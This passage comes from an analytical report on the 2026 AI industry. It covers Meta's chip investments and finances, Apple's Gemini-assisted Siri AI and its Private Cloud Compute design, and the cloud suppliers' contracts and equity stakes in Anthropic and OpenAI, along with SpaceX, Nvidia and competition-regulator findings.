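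If the lab fails, Meta can rent out its chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that short-term contracts at SpaceX's prices bring in about $50 billion a year per gigawatt, so 200 megawatts would earn $10 billion a year. Rental income makes it less risky to build too much, but it also gives Meta a financial reason to leave the race. Kan and colleagues would therefore take a long rental contract with no right to reclaim the chips as a sign that Meta was losing commitment.

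### Hardware, departures and investors

Owning data centers helps a company less when it designed them for a different job. Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026), in *Meta’s Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*, describe a server that Meta ordered with one general-purpose processor for each Nvidia GPU, instead of the standard one for every two. The extra processors helped Meta's recommendation systems but added cost with little benefit for language models. Ma and colleagues estimate that the design cost 14 percent more to own and run than the standard one, and believe that Meta's entire stock of that generation used it.

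Meta bought the normal version of the next Nvidia generation, so it can correct such mistakes. But Ma and colleagues report that it then ordered a reduced version of a new AMD chip, again for recommendations, before its leading AI researchers had a say. Some of Meta's compute may therefore be less useful to the lab than its chip count or gigawatts suggest.

They blame this partly on Meta's practice of cutting the lowest-rated 10 to 15 percent of staff at every six-month review, which rewards quick, visible projects. Chip engineers have left for Arm, Nvidia and startups since the start of 2026. Meta hired three managers from OpenAI's compute team in April, but one had quit by July. The departures affect hardware and data centers more than model research, where Meta has kept recruiting well-known people. They could still slow the lab if new chips arrive late or work badly.

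Investors have reason to worry about the cost. In the third quarter Meta spent $2.1 billion more than its operations brought in, whereas a year earlier it had $10.6 billion left over. The main cause was capital expenditure, which took about 106 percent of its operating cash flow. A $9.9 billion legal settlement also reduced its operating profit to $13 billion. On the day Meta reported these results, a judge in New Mexico ordered it to pay another $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. The penalty, which Meta plans to appeal, is more than two-thirds of its capital expenditure for the quarter.

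So far, investor pressure hasn't stopped the spending. Meta's shares rose more than 5 percent after the results, and the company plans a new class of non-voting shares, which it could use to raise money or pay staff while Zuckerberg keeps control. It is also scaling back Reality Labs, the virtual reality and smart-glasses division that Zuckerberg has funded through years of losses, and moving money from it to AI. Reality Labs still expects to lose about $15 billion in 2027.

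## Apple: building on Google's models

Apple gets much of its AI technology from Google, while Meta built its own lab to develop it. Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, runs on models that Apple developed with Google's help, for which it reportedly pays about $1 billion a year. Meta's capital expenditure averaged more than that every three days in the third quarter of 2026. Apple isn't competing to build the most capable model, but it largely controls how assistants reach iPhone owners.

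### What Apple released

Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) introduced Siri AI on June 8. The assistant can search a person's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen, look things up on the web and carry out tasks in apps. On an iPhone, it requires a 15 Pro or later model. Apple released it with iOS 27 on September 14 and added more languages on October 26. In November it was still a beta that people had to turn on themselves, according to *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now* (Stinson, 2026).

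Siri AI and related features use five models, which Apple calls the third generation of its Foundation Models.

| Model | Where it runs | Size or main use |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On the most capable devices | 20 billion parameters, 1 to 4 billion active at a time |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | Creating and editing images |
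| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's data centers | Complex reasoning and tasks that require tools |

A phone's working memory is too small for all 20 billion parameters of Core Advanced, so the phone keeps the full model in flash storage, and a small part of the model selects which sections to load for each request. Many large models make a new selection for every token, but flash storage is too slow for that, so Core Advanced mostly keeps one selection and updates it occasionally. The design also saves Apple money, because a request that runs on an iPhone uses a chip the customer has already bought, whereas Meta pays for computing every time someone uses its free agent.

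Apple's graders strongly preferred the new models to the old ones. They chose AFM 3 Cloud's answer on 64.7 percent of text prompts and the 2025 server model's on 8.7 percent, with no preference on the rest. The improvement is large, but the 2025 model was weak. Apple compared the new models only with its own models, and Epoch AI's September scores included no Apple models, so the results don't show how far Apple is from the frontier.

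### The path of one request

MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), which covers a briefing by Apple executives, reports that software called the System Orchestrator picks a model for each Siri request based on how complex the request is and how much personal information it needs. If someone asks when a friend's flight lands, for example, the software can search an index of the person's own content for the flight number. If a model on the phone can handle the request, the phone doesn't need to send that content to a server.

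For a harder request, the phone sends the necessary data to Private Cloud Compute, the server system Apple introduced in 2024. Apple promises that these servers delete the data once they have answered and that its staff can't read it. Apple may keep a record of the request's approximate size, the features involved and the time it took.

The current arrival time has to come from the web, which Siri searches using Apple's own World Knowledge Service, not Google Search. The privacy promise is weaker here because Apple may store all or part of the request under its *Search & Privacy* policy, although it doesn't link the request to the person's account. Siri then writes the text message using the App Toolbox, the set of actions it can perform inside apps.

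### What Google receives

Google receives nothing from requests that stay on the phone or on Apple's own servers, but requests that need AFM 3 Cloud Pro run in Google's data centers. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) notes that Apple had never before used Private Cloud Compute outside its own buildings.

Apple uses several technical barriers to keep Google from reading these requests. Its devices communicate only with software that Apple has signed, as one of its executives explained in Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). Nvidia and Intel chips isolate and encrypt the data while the model is using it, and Google's Titan chip checks that each machine has started up correctly. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, components that could leak data need security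 checks rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors. So Google couldn't defeat those checks by tampering with its own chip alone.

Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) give a matching account from Google's side in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*. Both companies have an interest in making the system sound secure, and Apple acknowledged in June that it would phase in the full protections over the summer. But Apple promised to publish the software and give outside researchers access to working servers, which would make a false claim easier to expose.

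Google gets some data directly from iPhone users. If someone points the camera at an object and taps the Google Search button, Google receives the image but not the person's IP address. Apple may also send a small random sample of search queries to "search tools" to check the quality of its results. It doesn't name those tools, so Google's could be among them. As the host, Google can presumably see how much computing capacity Apple uses. But if the protections work, it can't read people's conversations with Siri or use them to improve Gemini.

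### "Powered by Gemini" and "none"

*Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* (Lovejoy, 2026) explains that Google uses the name Gemini for both a family of models and an assistant. Many reports describe Siri AI as powered by Gemini, but Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, told reporters, "The amount of the Google Assistant we use is none." *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* (Miller, 2026) quotes him as saying that Siri AI does not use the Gemini app, its code, Google Search or the models that Google offers its own customers. His statements do not rule out using Gemini to help create Apple's models.

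At the same briefing, Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said the company had trained four of the five models on proprietary data and "refined" them with the output of Gemini's frontier models. This is distillation, the method Meta used for Muse Glimmer. Apple also trained on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

It is less clear how much of Cloud Pro comes from Gemini. In a joint statement that Google (2026) published on January 12, the companies said Apple's next models would be "based on" Gemini models and cloud technology. That could mean Apple began with Gemini's weights. In June Apple (2026) used the vaguer phrase "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models". Subramanya said only that Cloud Pro's quality was similar to that of Gemini's frontier models. Apple wrote in its technical account that all five models started from a common foundation, but didn't identify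 it.

Gulf News' *Apple bets on AI again*, an AFP report, goes further, stating that Apple used a version of Gemini instead of any of its own technology. That claim is hard to reconcile with the detailed account of Core Advanced, which uses a technique from Apple's own researchers. Google probably contributed a great deal to the models' abilities, while Apple adapted the models to its devices and built the assistant around them.

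### The delay and the agreement

Apple first showed a more personal Siri in June 2024 and used it heavily to market the iPhone 16. In March 2025, according to The Keyword, Apple postponed the new features while Mike Rockwell's team rebuilt the assistant around a large language model. Rockwell, who had recently taken charge of Siri, later said Apple "tore [Siri] to the ground" (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*). Buyers sued over the missing features, and Apple settled for $250 million.

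Apple released its own language models in 2024 and 2025, but in January 2026 it announced that Google's technology was the most capable foundation for its next ones. The choice was reasonable at the time, since Gemini 3.1 Pro led a widely watched index the following month. The agreement lasts several years, and Tim Cook handed over to John Ternus as Apple's chief executive in September, so someone other than Cook will probably decide whether to renew it.

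The companies didn't disclose the price, but *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* collects the reported terms. Bloomberg put the payment at $1 billion a year and said Apple would get access to a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, while the Financial Times described a cloud-computing contract, not a license. OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 was about 16 times the payment Bloomberg reported. Apple also has other AI expenses, such as its own servers and engineers. Google pays Apple far more, tens of billions of dollars a year, to be the default search engine in Safari.

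### Dependence or a cheaper strategy

One reading of the agreement is that Apple has left the frontier contest and now depends on a rival. Apple couldn't build a good enough assistant alone after two years of trying, so it turned to Google, whose Android system is the iPhone's main competitor. AFP notes that Google had already given its own users many of the features Apple announced in June.

The other reading is that Apple has found a cheaper way to offer AI. The blogger John Gruber told AFP that Apple was betting it could benefit without spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on infrastructure. Apple's purchase commitments in August were a fourteenth of Google's, which is consistent with that bet. On this view, Apple can change suppliers when a better or cheaper model appears, because it owns the phone, the operating system and the connection to people's apps.

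**Apple could switch models, but the change would be slow.** The System Orchestrator sits between the user and the model, so Apple could replace a model without changing how Siri looks. Apple already offers app developers a similar choice. Its *What's new in AI & machine learning* describes a common interface that lets an app use Apple's models, Claude, Gemini or others, and change models during a session.

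Replacing the models behind Siri would take more work. Other cloud companies also rent out Nvidia chips, but Apple's security design for Cloud Pro includes Google's Titan chip and software that the two companies wrote together. Apple could perhaps manage without Cloud Pro for a while. In Apple's own tests, Cloud Pro raised overall satisfaction with text answers by only about 10 percent over AFM 3 Cloud, which runs on Apple's servers. The difference may be larger on long tasks, which are Cloud Pro's main purpose.

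Apple would find it harder to replace Google's help with training. To use another lab's models for distillation, it would have to negotiate a new agreement, retrain its own models and compress them again for its devices. Five months passed between the announcement of the Google deal and the first test version of Siri AI, and the work probably began before the announcement. Apple would therefore find it most practical to change suppliers between generations of models, and it couldn't respond quickly to a sudden dispute.

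**The agreement doesn't appear to be exclusive.** The joint statement doesn't mention exclusivity, though the contract isn't public. Apple also lets people add outside assistants as extensions. One is ChatGPT, and users can send it images from the camera.

Apple's freedom to switch suppliers matters because the ranking of the labs changes often. Google had fallen behind by August and was close to the lead again in October. If Google had stayed behind, Apple's next models would probably have been weaker too. But Apple could have looked for another supplier, whereas Google had to recover through its own research.

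**Regulators limit Apple's control over its users.** At launch, Siri AI wasn't available on iPhones or iPads in the European Union, or on any device in China. Apple attributed the delay in China to regulatory requirements. In Europe it blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that regulators interpret as requiring Apple to give rival assistants the same access to people's devices as Siri AI.

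Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) argues that this would be dangerous because security researchers have already shown that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Apple proposed giving other assistants safe access through an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, and wanted 18 months to introduce it. The European Commission refused. According to Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that Apple was "simply unable to develop interoperability solutions" that met European privacy and security standards.

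Apple's security concern is plausible, but it also has a commercial reason to resist. If ChatGPT or Claude could read messages and operate apps as freely as Siri, people could choose the assistant with the best model, and Apple would lose much of its advantage. Its willingness to launch without European iPhones suggests it considers the terms of access very important, whatever its reason.

**Early users disagree about Siri AI.** After a month with the test version, Christoffel (2026) found in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for* that it did all the main things it was supposed to do. Viticci wrote in July, in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, that the models felt two years old but that Siri AI would probably succeed with ordinary users and threaten ChatGPT's free audience. In the September review *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci still preferred ChatGPT for anything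 beyond simple factual questions, but described Siri's advantages over better models: it comes with the device, knows about the user and can act inside everyday apps.

Stinson collected complaints from Reddit, where one person said Siri gave them only some of the remaining items on a shopping list. Others said it couldn't turn on lights or understand certain accents. Reviewers and Reddit users aren't a representative sample, and people often ignore assistants that come with their devices. Figures on how many iPhone owners switch Siri AI on and keep using it would be much better evidence.

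iPhone sales offer some support for Apple's decision to wait. AFP reports that they grew by double digits in nearly every market in the first quarter of 2026, before Siri AI was available. Demand for the iPhone 17 may explain the growth, but a poor assistant clearly hadn't driven most buyers away. Apple therefore has less to lose from a mediocre model than OpenAI or Anthropic, which depend on selling access to theirs.

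### Reaching users without a frontier model

Apple isn't among the leaders in model capability and shows no sign of trying to join them. It therefore has little bearing on whether the contest to build the best models is between two companies, but it does affect which companies reach users, because it sets the terms on which other companies' assistants work on the iPhone.

The Google agreement also makes user counts harder to interpret. People who talk to Siri AI benefit from Gemini's training, but they aren't using Google's assistant. If Siri takes free users from ChatGPT, OpenAI will lose part of its audience to Apple, not Google. Google earns little directly from the agreement, since $1 billion a year is less than 1 percent of Google Cloud's annualized third-quarter revenue.

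## Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and Nvidia: suppliers that also train models

Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and Nvidia train their own models and also sell computing power or chips to the leading AI labs, whereas Apple buys AI technology from one of those labs. Of the four suppliers, SpaceX was closest to the frontier in September 2026, about five months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it rents a large amount of compute to Anthropic. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia affect the contest mainly by selling to OpenAI and Anthropic and owning shares in them.

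### Contracts and stakes

Anthropic's contracts are easier to check than OpenAI's because Anthropic had to describe them in the prospectus for its stock market listing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the dates and minimum payments as of November 2. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a higher minimum for Microsoft from the final prospectus. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the two largest holdings. The OpenAI rows rely on company announcements and press reports.

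| Supplier | Customer | Contract | Supplier's stake in the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | 13.4%, November 2026 |
| Amazon | Anthropic | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | 14.6%, November 2026 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | At least $47.2 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | Bought $1 billion of shares in November 2026, and owned some already |
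| SpaceX | Anthropic | Up to $120.5 billion, May 2026 into 2029 | – |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | Supplies chips through cloud companies | Bought $10 billion of shares in November 2026 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $250 billion of further cloud purchases, agreed in October 2025 | About 27%, October 2025 |
| Amazon | OpenAI | Cloud contract, February 2026 | $50 billion agreed in February 2026, part of it conditional |
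| Nvidia | OpenAI | About $600 billion of servers through 2030 | $30 billion agreed in February 2026 |
| Google | OpenAI | Has rented out chips since 2025; OpenAI planned in October 2026 to buy some | – |

Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much firmer than its SpaceX contracts. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic owes the first three suppliers the minimum even if it uses less capacity than it expected. It can end those contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, although it can drop any capacity that Microsoft never delivers. Either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel their contracts with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic may never spend most of the $120.5 billion maximum.

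Sean calculates that the three minimums come to roughly $34 billion a year if spread evenly over the contracts. Anthropic's own customers have made few such commitments. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, note that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

Several of Anthropic's suppliers have also invested in it. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of shares to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each. Critics often call such deals circular, because a supplier's investment can return to it as sales. But these investments are only a small part of Anthropic's finances. The $26.0 billion would cover about nine months of its minimum payments to the three cloud companies.

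The suppliers' shares in Anthropic carry no votes. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single share of a special class, so Amazon and Google can't use their shares to choose its directors or block a decision. Any power they have over Anthropic comes from their contracts with it.

### Amazon

Amazon supplies Anthropic with Trainium, a chip Amazon designs. Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier, Amazon's campus in Indiana, had Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, which would be roughly two-fifths of all the compute Anthropic used. In April 2026 the companies agreed on several more gigawatts of capacity, with one due that year.

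Amazon has tied further investment in Anthropic to Anthropic's growing use of Amazon's data centers. It bought about $5 billion of Anthropic's shares in April and offered up to $15 billion more. According to Zinner, Anthropic can draw the extra money in steps of $5 billion as it reaches milestones for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements.

Amazon put about $18 billion into Anthropic, and its Anthropic shares were worth $161 billion on paper at the offering price of $83. At the $110 that Pejic reported for December 1, they would be worth about $213 billion. Amazon also holds loans that convert into a fixed number of shares at about $3.37 each. The contract limits how much it can convert at once, but full conversion would raise its holding to 23.6 percent.

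Amazon's own models have been less successful. Its Nova models compete with Claude, but the newest one on the Epoch index in September dated from December 2024. Epoch AI judged in early 2026 that Google's and Meta's labs were much more advanced than Amazon's or Microsoft's.

On December 1 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. If one attempt costs 10 cents with Ergo and $1 with Opus, each completed task costs about 15 cents with Ergo and $1.18 with Opus. A customer who can tell which attempts failed could also try Ergo first and send only the failures to Opus. For 100 tasks, that would cost $45, compared with $100 for using Opus alone.

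Amazon chose the test, so the scores may overstate Ergo's ability. Even so, Ergo scored well below a model that Anthropic had already surpassed with Claude Fable 5.2. Ergo makes more sense as a product for a cloud company, because Amazon can earn money by renting servers to customers who run Ergo, Claude or OpenAI's models, and it can sell a cheap model to those who can't afford the best one.

### Microsoft

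Microsoft has a similar position, but it depends much more on OpenAI. When the two companies restructured their partnership in October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held about 27 percent of OpenAI and could pursue the most advanced AI on its own or with other partners. Later funding rounds have probably reduced its stake. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) still listed that plan a year later.

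The companies revised the agreement again in July 2026. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reports that Microsoft gave up exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products. In October OpenAI announced that it would offer its models on Google Cloud. Microsoft thus lost an advantage over other cloud providers, and OpenAI could sell its models in more places.

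Microsoft still earns a great deal from OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought it $10 billion in the quarter that ended on September 30, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue and more than it made from Xbox. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) puts the total for the year to June at $24.1 billion, including a share of OpenAI's revenue. The latest quarterly amount was therefore about 1.7 times that year's quarterly average.

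OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter was also about $10 billion. Microsoft therefore earned about as much from OpenAI as OpenAI earned from all its customers, and OpenAI had to cover its other costs with other money, largely from investors. If investors became less willing to fund OpenAI, as Pejic expects, Microsoft would be one of the first companies affected. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, cites an analysis that attributes about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI.

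Microsoft's agreement with Anthropic reduces that risk a little. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to spend $30 billion on Azure, and Microsoft committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic's minimum spending commitment has since risen to $47.2 billion. That averages about $7 billion a year over the contract, less than Microsoft received from OpenAI in a single quarter.

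Microsoft's own models have played a small part so far. In August 2025 it introduced MAI-1-preview, a general-purpose model trained on about 15,000 H100 chips. By the end of that year, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s for all its work. A single training run uses less than a company's total, but the difference suggests that Microsoft wasn't yet spending on its own models at the scale of the leading labs. Microsoft has since drafted a code of conduct for its future models, so it evidently intends to keep training them.

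Microsoft could in principle move faster than a new entrant because it already owns one of the largest stocks of AI chips. But it would first have to find chips it hasn't promised to customers. It would also be competing with OpenAI, in which it owns a large stake and which provides a tenth of Microsoft's revenue. Unless OpenAI struggles, Microsoft has little reason to take that risk.

### SpaceX

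SpaceX entered the contest in February 2026, when it bought xAI, which makes the Grok models. Until then, only xAI among the large companies devoted to AI models owned most of its compute, according to Epoch AI. xAI's main data centers, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, are near Memphis.

In May SpaceX began renting computing capacity to a rival, Anthropic, which took all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Further agreements through October raised the possible total to $120.5 billion. Once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December, the bill will be about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter. That is almost as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

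Through the rental, Anthropic provided about 35 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the most recent quarter and was its largest customer, ahead of the US government, as Parekh (2026) reports in *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI*. The money also helped SpaceX's AI unit earn its first profit.

SpaceX has rented out an entire data center, but it can reclaim the chips. The rental is therefore weaker evidence of lost interest in building the best model than the warning sign that Kan and colleagues described for Meta, a long rental with no such right. If SpaceX gives notice as soon as the initial periods end, it will regain its chips around April and June 2027. It was also planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and by mid-2026 it had nearly doubled its own lab's compute in six months despite the rental.

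SpaceX's models are still behind. *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said on November 10 that the then-unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. He also predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. The admission is more informative than the prediction, because a chief executive has no commercial reason to understate how good the company's model is.

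Even if the prediction is right, SpaceX may not take the lead. Opus 5.5 shared first place on the Epoch index in October, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored five points higher in November. If Grok 5 only just passes Opus 5.5 in January or February, SpaceX will have matched October's best score at least three months after it was set. That would still improve on its five-month lag in September and bring SpaceX close to the leader group.

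### Nvidia, and Google as a rival chip supplier

Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone in the race, so it benefits more from total spending than from any one lab's success. But it is also heavily exposed to OpenAI financially. According to Parekh, it promised in August to provide more than $100 billion in credit support for a data center project in Ohio, where OpenAI will use only Nvidia's chips. Such support makes lenders more willing to finance a project because Nvidia takes on some of their risk. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Nvidia could lose future sales and also have to cover part of the debt.

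The arrangement also helps Nvidia keep a customer that has other options. OpenAI began renting Google's TPUs in 2025. Nvidia then made a new deal with OpenAI, which said it had no current plans to use TPUs. By October 2026, however, OpenAI was planning to buy TPUs and had advertised for an engineer to adapt its best models to them for training and inference. OpenAI has also designed a chip with Broadcom, and it uses or plans to use chips from AMD, Amazon and the startup Cerebras.

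Nvidia trains its own models, called Nemotron, and publishes their weights. In September the best of them was about 17 months behind the leader on the Epoch index. Nvidia benefits from this work even without a frontier model, because companies that build on Nemotron need chips to run it, and Nvidia's engineers learn what the next chips should do well. A model good enough to take customers from OpenAI would put Nvidia in competition with one of its largest buyers.

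Google is now the most important alternative to Nvidia. Its Gemini models compete with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but it also supplies all three companies. Anthropic's commitments involving Google's chips came to roughly $400 billion in October, about half of its total at the time. They include its cloud contract with Google, TPU systems leased through Broadcom, and an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031. Meta also rents computing power from Google. Of the other four labs in Epoch AI's estimates of compute use, only SpaceX's does not seem to be a Google customer.

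Oracle plans to offer Google's TPUs in its own cloud from 2027, and Amazon will start selling its Trainium chips for use outside its data centers late that year. A lab can bargain with Nvidia, Google and Amazon only if it has done the engineering work needed to switch between their chips. Anthropic has spent years building software that divides its work among different chips and clouds (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A smaller lab would find that difficult to copy.

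### How a supplier profits when a rival leads

Suppose a business moves $100 of spending from Gemini to Claude and buys Claude through its Google Cloud account. Google loses the Gemini sale but keeps a fee. Anthropic spent 58 percent of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, so on average about $58 of the $100 would go to its suppliers, including some to Google as rent. Google also has a claim to 13.4 percent of any profit Anthropic eventually makes.

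The cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to Lichtenberg. That is about $14.6 billion of the company's $33.2 billion in revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a reason to promote Claude to their customers even though they also sell their own models.

If Google profits from Claude, it might compete less hard against it. Economists have a way to estimate how much a stake like this weakens competition. In *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), O'Brien and Salop considered a company that owns a fraction b of a rival but has no control over it. The owner keeps b of every dollar the rival earns, so it loses less when a customer switches. In a simple model where companies compete by choosing how much to sell, this adds one term to the sum of squared market shares:

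s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ² + b × (owner's share) × (rival's share)

Menlo Ventures estimates that Google has 9 percent of American business spending on APIs and Anthropic has 55 percent. With b at 0.134, the extra term is 0.134 × 0.09 × 0.55, or about 0.007, which raises the sum from 0.407 to 0.414. Google's stake alone therefore hardly changes the effective number of competitors, which falls from 2.46 to 2.42. The effect would be larger if Google regained market share or bought more of Anthropic. The formula also leaves out the fees and rent, which Google starts to earn long before Anthropic makes a profit.

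### What a supplier can withhold

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers may put their own compute needs, or those of "competitors in which they have invested", first. Two of those suppliers, Amazon and Microsoft, already own large stakes in OpenAI. When chips are scarce, Google has to choose between training Gemini and serving Anthropic, and Amazon has to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which it has invested in.

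A supplier also learns a lot about its customer. Forlini notes that Anthropic expects the cloud companies to learn about its compute needs, which could help them plan their own products. The cloud companies can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on their marketplaces. A company that knows when a rival has ordered a large block of chips can guess fairly well when the rival's next big training run will start.

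The credibility of a threat to withdraw would depend on how much each side needs the other. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Adding it Up* that Anthropic's yearly commitments to its suppliers equal 63 percent of total revenue for SpaceX, 4.1 percent for Alphabet, 2.1 percent for Microsoft and 1.5 percent for Amazon. The figures for Alphabet and Amazon are low partly because both companies have large businesses outside the cloud. Anthropic's minimum payments equal about 13 percent of Google's cloud revenue and about 6 percent of Amazon's, at the third quarter's pace.

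SpaceX therefore has the clearest right to withdraw, but it would also lose the most by doing so. It might withdraw anyway if Grok 5 is good enough that SpaceX needs the chips for it, or it might threaten to withdraw unless Anthropic pays more. Anthropic could also threaten to withdraw if compute becomes cheaper. The first opportunity for either company comes in early 2027. Losing the whole supply at once would be a serious setback for Anthropic, because few other suppliers could provide that much capacity within 90 days.

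Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon run for seven and ten years, which gives it more security, but capacity can still arrive late. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were behind schedule, so some of its customers may have to wait.

Suppliers can also hold back money. Google can delay part of its financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets, which would cut off the money when Anthropic most needed it (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Google's $10 billion share purchase in November halved the amount Anthropic could still request, to $10 billion (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). That amount matters little now, because Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales and could manage without the rest of Google's financing.

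Anthropic is trying to depend less on its rivals through a program called Anthropic Direct. Partners will find the land, power and buildings and run the data centers, while Anthropic leases the equipment in them. Its five-year lease with Broadcom totals $125.2 billion in rent, and Broadcom has offered up to $42 billion in loans to help pay it. The program makes Anthropic less dependent on Google's data centers, but Anthropic still relies on Google for chip design because the leased systems use TPUs, which Google and Broadcom design together.

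### What competition authorities have found

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), examines Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's agreements with Anthropic.

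The staff found that the cloud companies had received large stakes, shares of revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to limit whom their partners dealt with. The labs had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that the partnerships could harm competition by making it harder for other developers to get compute and skilled engineers, raising the cost of switching to another cloud, and giving the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lacked. The report was a market study and did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law.

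Events since then have strengthened some of these concerns and weakened others. Anthropic now warns investors about the information its suppliers can see. Its minimum payments to Google and Amazon have grown to several times what the two companies have invested in it, so the idea that suppliers are simply getting their own money back explains less of the spending than it did. Switching suppliers has become easier for the largest labs in one respect. OpenAI relied almost entirely on Microsoft for several years but now also buys capacity from Oracle, Amazon and Google. The concern about access for other developers is harder to dismiss, because the largest labs have reserved so much capacity for years ahead.

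Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether the same three partnerships counted as mergers and declined to open a full investigation into any of them. In September 2024 it found that Anthropic's British business was too small for the Amazon deal to fall under its merger powers. Two months later it decided that Google hadn't gained enough influence over Anthropic for their partnership to count as a merger. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had significant influence over OpenAI but had not taken control of it.

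These decisions support the partnerships less than they may appear to. The CMA ruled only on whether it had the power to investigate the deals, not on whether they were good for competition. Its findings about Anthropic also date from when the company was far smaller. Anthropic's revenue is now large enough that the reason for setting aside the Amazon deal might not apply to a new one.

The structure of the newer deals may still keep them outside merger rules. Google's contract limits it to 14.99 percent of Anthropic unless it waives the limit. Under its guidance, the CMA may examine any shareholding of 15 percent or more for signs of influence. Anthropic hasn't explained the figure, but avoiding regulators' attention is a plausible reason.

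Bloomberg reported in late 2024 that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened a broader investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud and AI businesses. Lina Khan, who led the FTC when it began studying the partnerships, said in the week of Anthropic's stock market listing that the suppliers' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, according to Lichtenberg. A test based on ownership and votes would miss much of that conflict, since Google could slow Anthropic far more by delivering chips late than by selling its stake.

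## Chinese companies and downloadable models

In early December 2026, the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available American models. Moonshot has published the model's weights. No Chinese company has ever led the Epoch Capabilities Index, and US chip controls make it hard for one to do so. But Chinese labs shorten the time during which only the leaders have a new capability.

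### Large firms and small labs

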